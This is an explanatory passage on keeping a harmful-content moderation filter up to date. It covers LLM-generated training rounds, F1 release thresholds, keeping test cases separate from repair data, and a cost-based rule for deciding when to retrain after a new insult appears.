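1. Language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. When the problem is a new topic, the harmless half covers the same topic, so that the filter can't use the topic as a shortcut.
2. Other checks remove examples with wrong labels or missing fields.
3. The current filter classifies each remaining example eight times. The software keeps every example on which the filter makes a mistake or is unsure, plus a smaller number of easy ones.
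4. The company trains a new filter from the original base model on all the data kept so far, including data from earlier rounds.
5. The new filter goes into use if its F1 on the new problem is at least 95 (out of 100) and its F1 on every earlier problem has dropped by no more than 5 points. Otherwise it gets corrective training or a new batch of examples. After two failures, a person takes over.

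An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new problems without a human taking over. The exception involved a language with little available text, in which the language models wrote poor examples.

Including easy examples in the third step reduced false alarms. When the researchers trained the filter only on difficult examples for a problem about gambling advice, it wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless messages. When they included some easy ones, it flagged 1.5%. Most of the difficult examples were harmful messages that the old filter had missed, so training on them alone made the filter flag too much. Training only on insults, as the website did, was a cruder form of the same mistake.

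After six rounds, the filter had F1 scores between 96 and 99 on its test sets of real traffic for all six problems. Its scores on six general safety benchmarks had changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points since the start. This is good evidence that repeated repairs don't have to make a classifier worse. But if the published scores come from the same test cases that decide whether a version goes into use, they are somewhat too high, because developers can try again after a version fails. The limit of 5 points also applies to each round separately, so small losses could add up over many rounds. Comparing each new version with the best earlier score would prevent this.

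The novelty score could miss "kettle" because posts that use it as an insult look much like older posts. User reports and decisions that moderators overturn are more likely to reveal a new meaning of an old word.

### Keeping fresh tests apart from repair data

Once a test case has been used for training, it can no longer show whether the classifier has learned the behaviour or only that case. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept this loss because AdaTest makes new tests cheaply, while a suite like CheckList takes too much work to use up. The website can protect its tests with a few rules:

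- **Divide the material before the repair begins.** Ming and colleagues set aside the examples that start a round before they draw the test set.
- **Divide by template, prompt and author, not by sentence.** If one half of a template's sentences goes into training and the other half into the test, the filter can pass by recognising the template.
- **Leave at least one related behaviour out of the repair.** For instance, the testers could train on appliances and objections and use posts by self-described kettles only for testing. Good results there would suggest that the filter has learned more than the examples.
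- **Include real posts.** They show whether a repair works only on generated text.
- **Keep one set that nobody uses during development.** The testers run it once, when they think the repair is finished, and replace it if the filter fails.

The website can keep running its older tests on every version of the filter, as long as none of the cases enter the training data. It should count both the cases a new version corrects and the cases it breaks. If a new filter corrects 12 cases and breaks 10 others, its failure rate barely changes, but 10 users who used to get a right answer now get a wrong one.

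### When to test again and when to retrain

The classifier needs a complete new test after any retraining, even on unchanged data, because a different random seed can change the results on rare inputs without changing held-out accuracy. It also needs one after a new threshold, a new house rule, a change in the software that prepares the posts, or the arrival of posts from a new source. Between these events, a monthly test on recent posts would catch gradual changes, with an extra test when a word suddenly becomes common.

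*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) recommends avoiding fixed retraining schedules where possible, because most of the runs would be unnecessary and frequent retraining can fit a classifier to features that soon change again. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods that retrain whenever they detect a shift also do so far too often if retraining is expensive. The method it proposes forecasts how accurate the old and new models will be and weighs the expected errors against the cost of retraining. It did better than existing methods on seven datasets.

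*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simpler rule, which is to retrain when

probability of a real change > cost of retraining / cost of staying out of date

Suppose a new filter costs the website $3,000 in labels, computing and tests, and the new insult causes 12,000 mistakes among the million posts the website receives each month. If each mistake costs 50 cents in complaints and moderators' time, three more months with the old filter would cost $18,000. Retraining is worthwhile if the probability that the change is real is above 3,000/18,000, or about 17%. After 120 failures in 200 checked cases, and a similar rate on real posts, the website can be nearly certain that it is real. A small rise in one month's novelty scores would justify labeling some posts first, which costs much less than a new filter.
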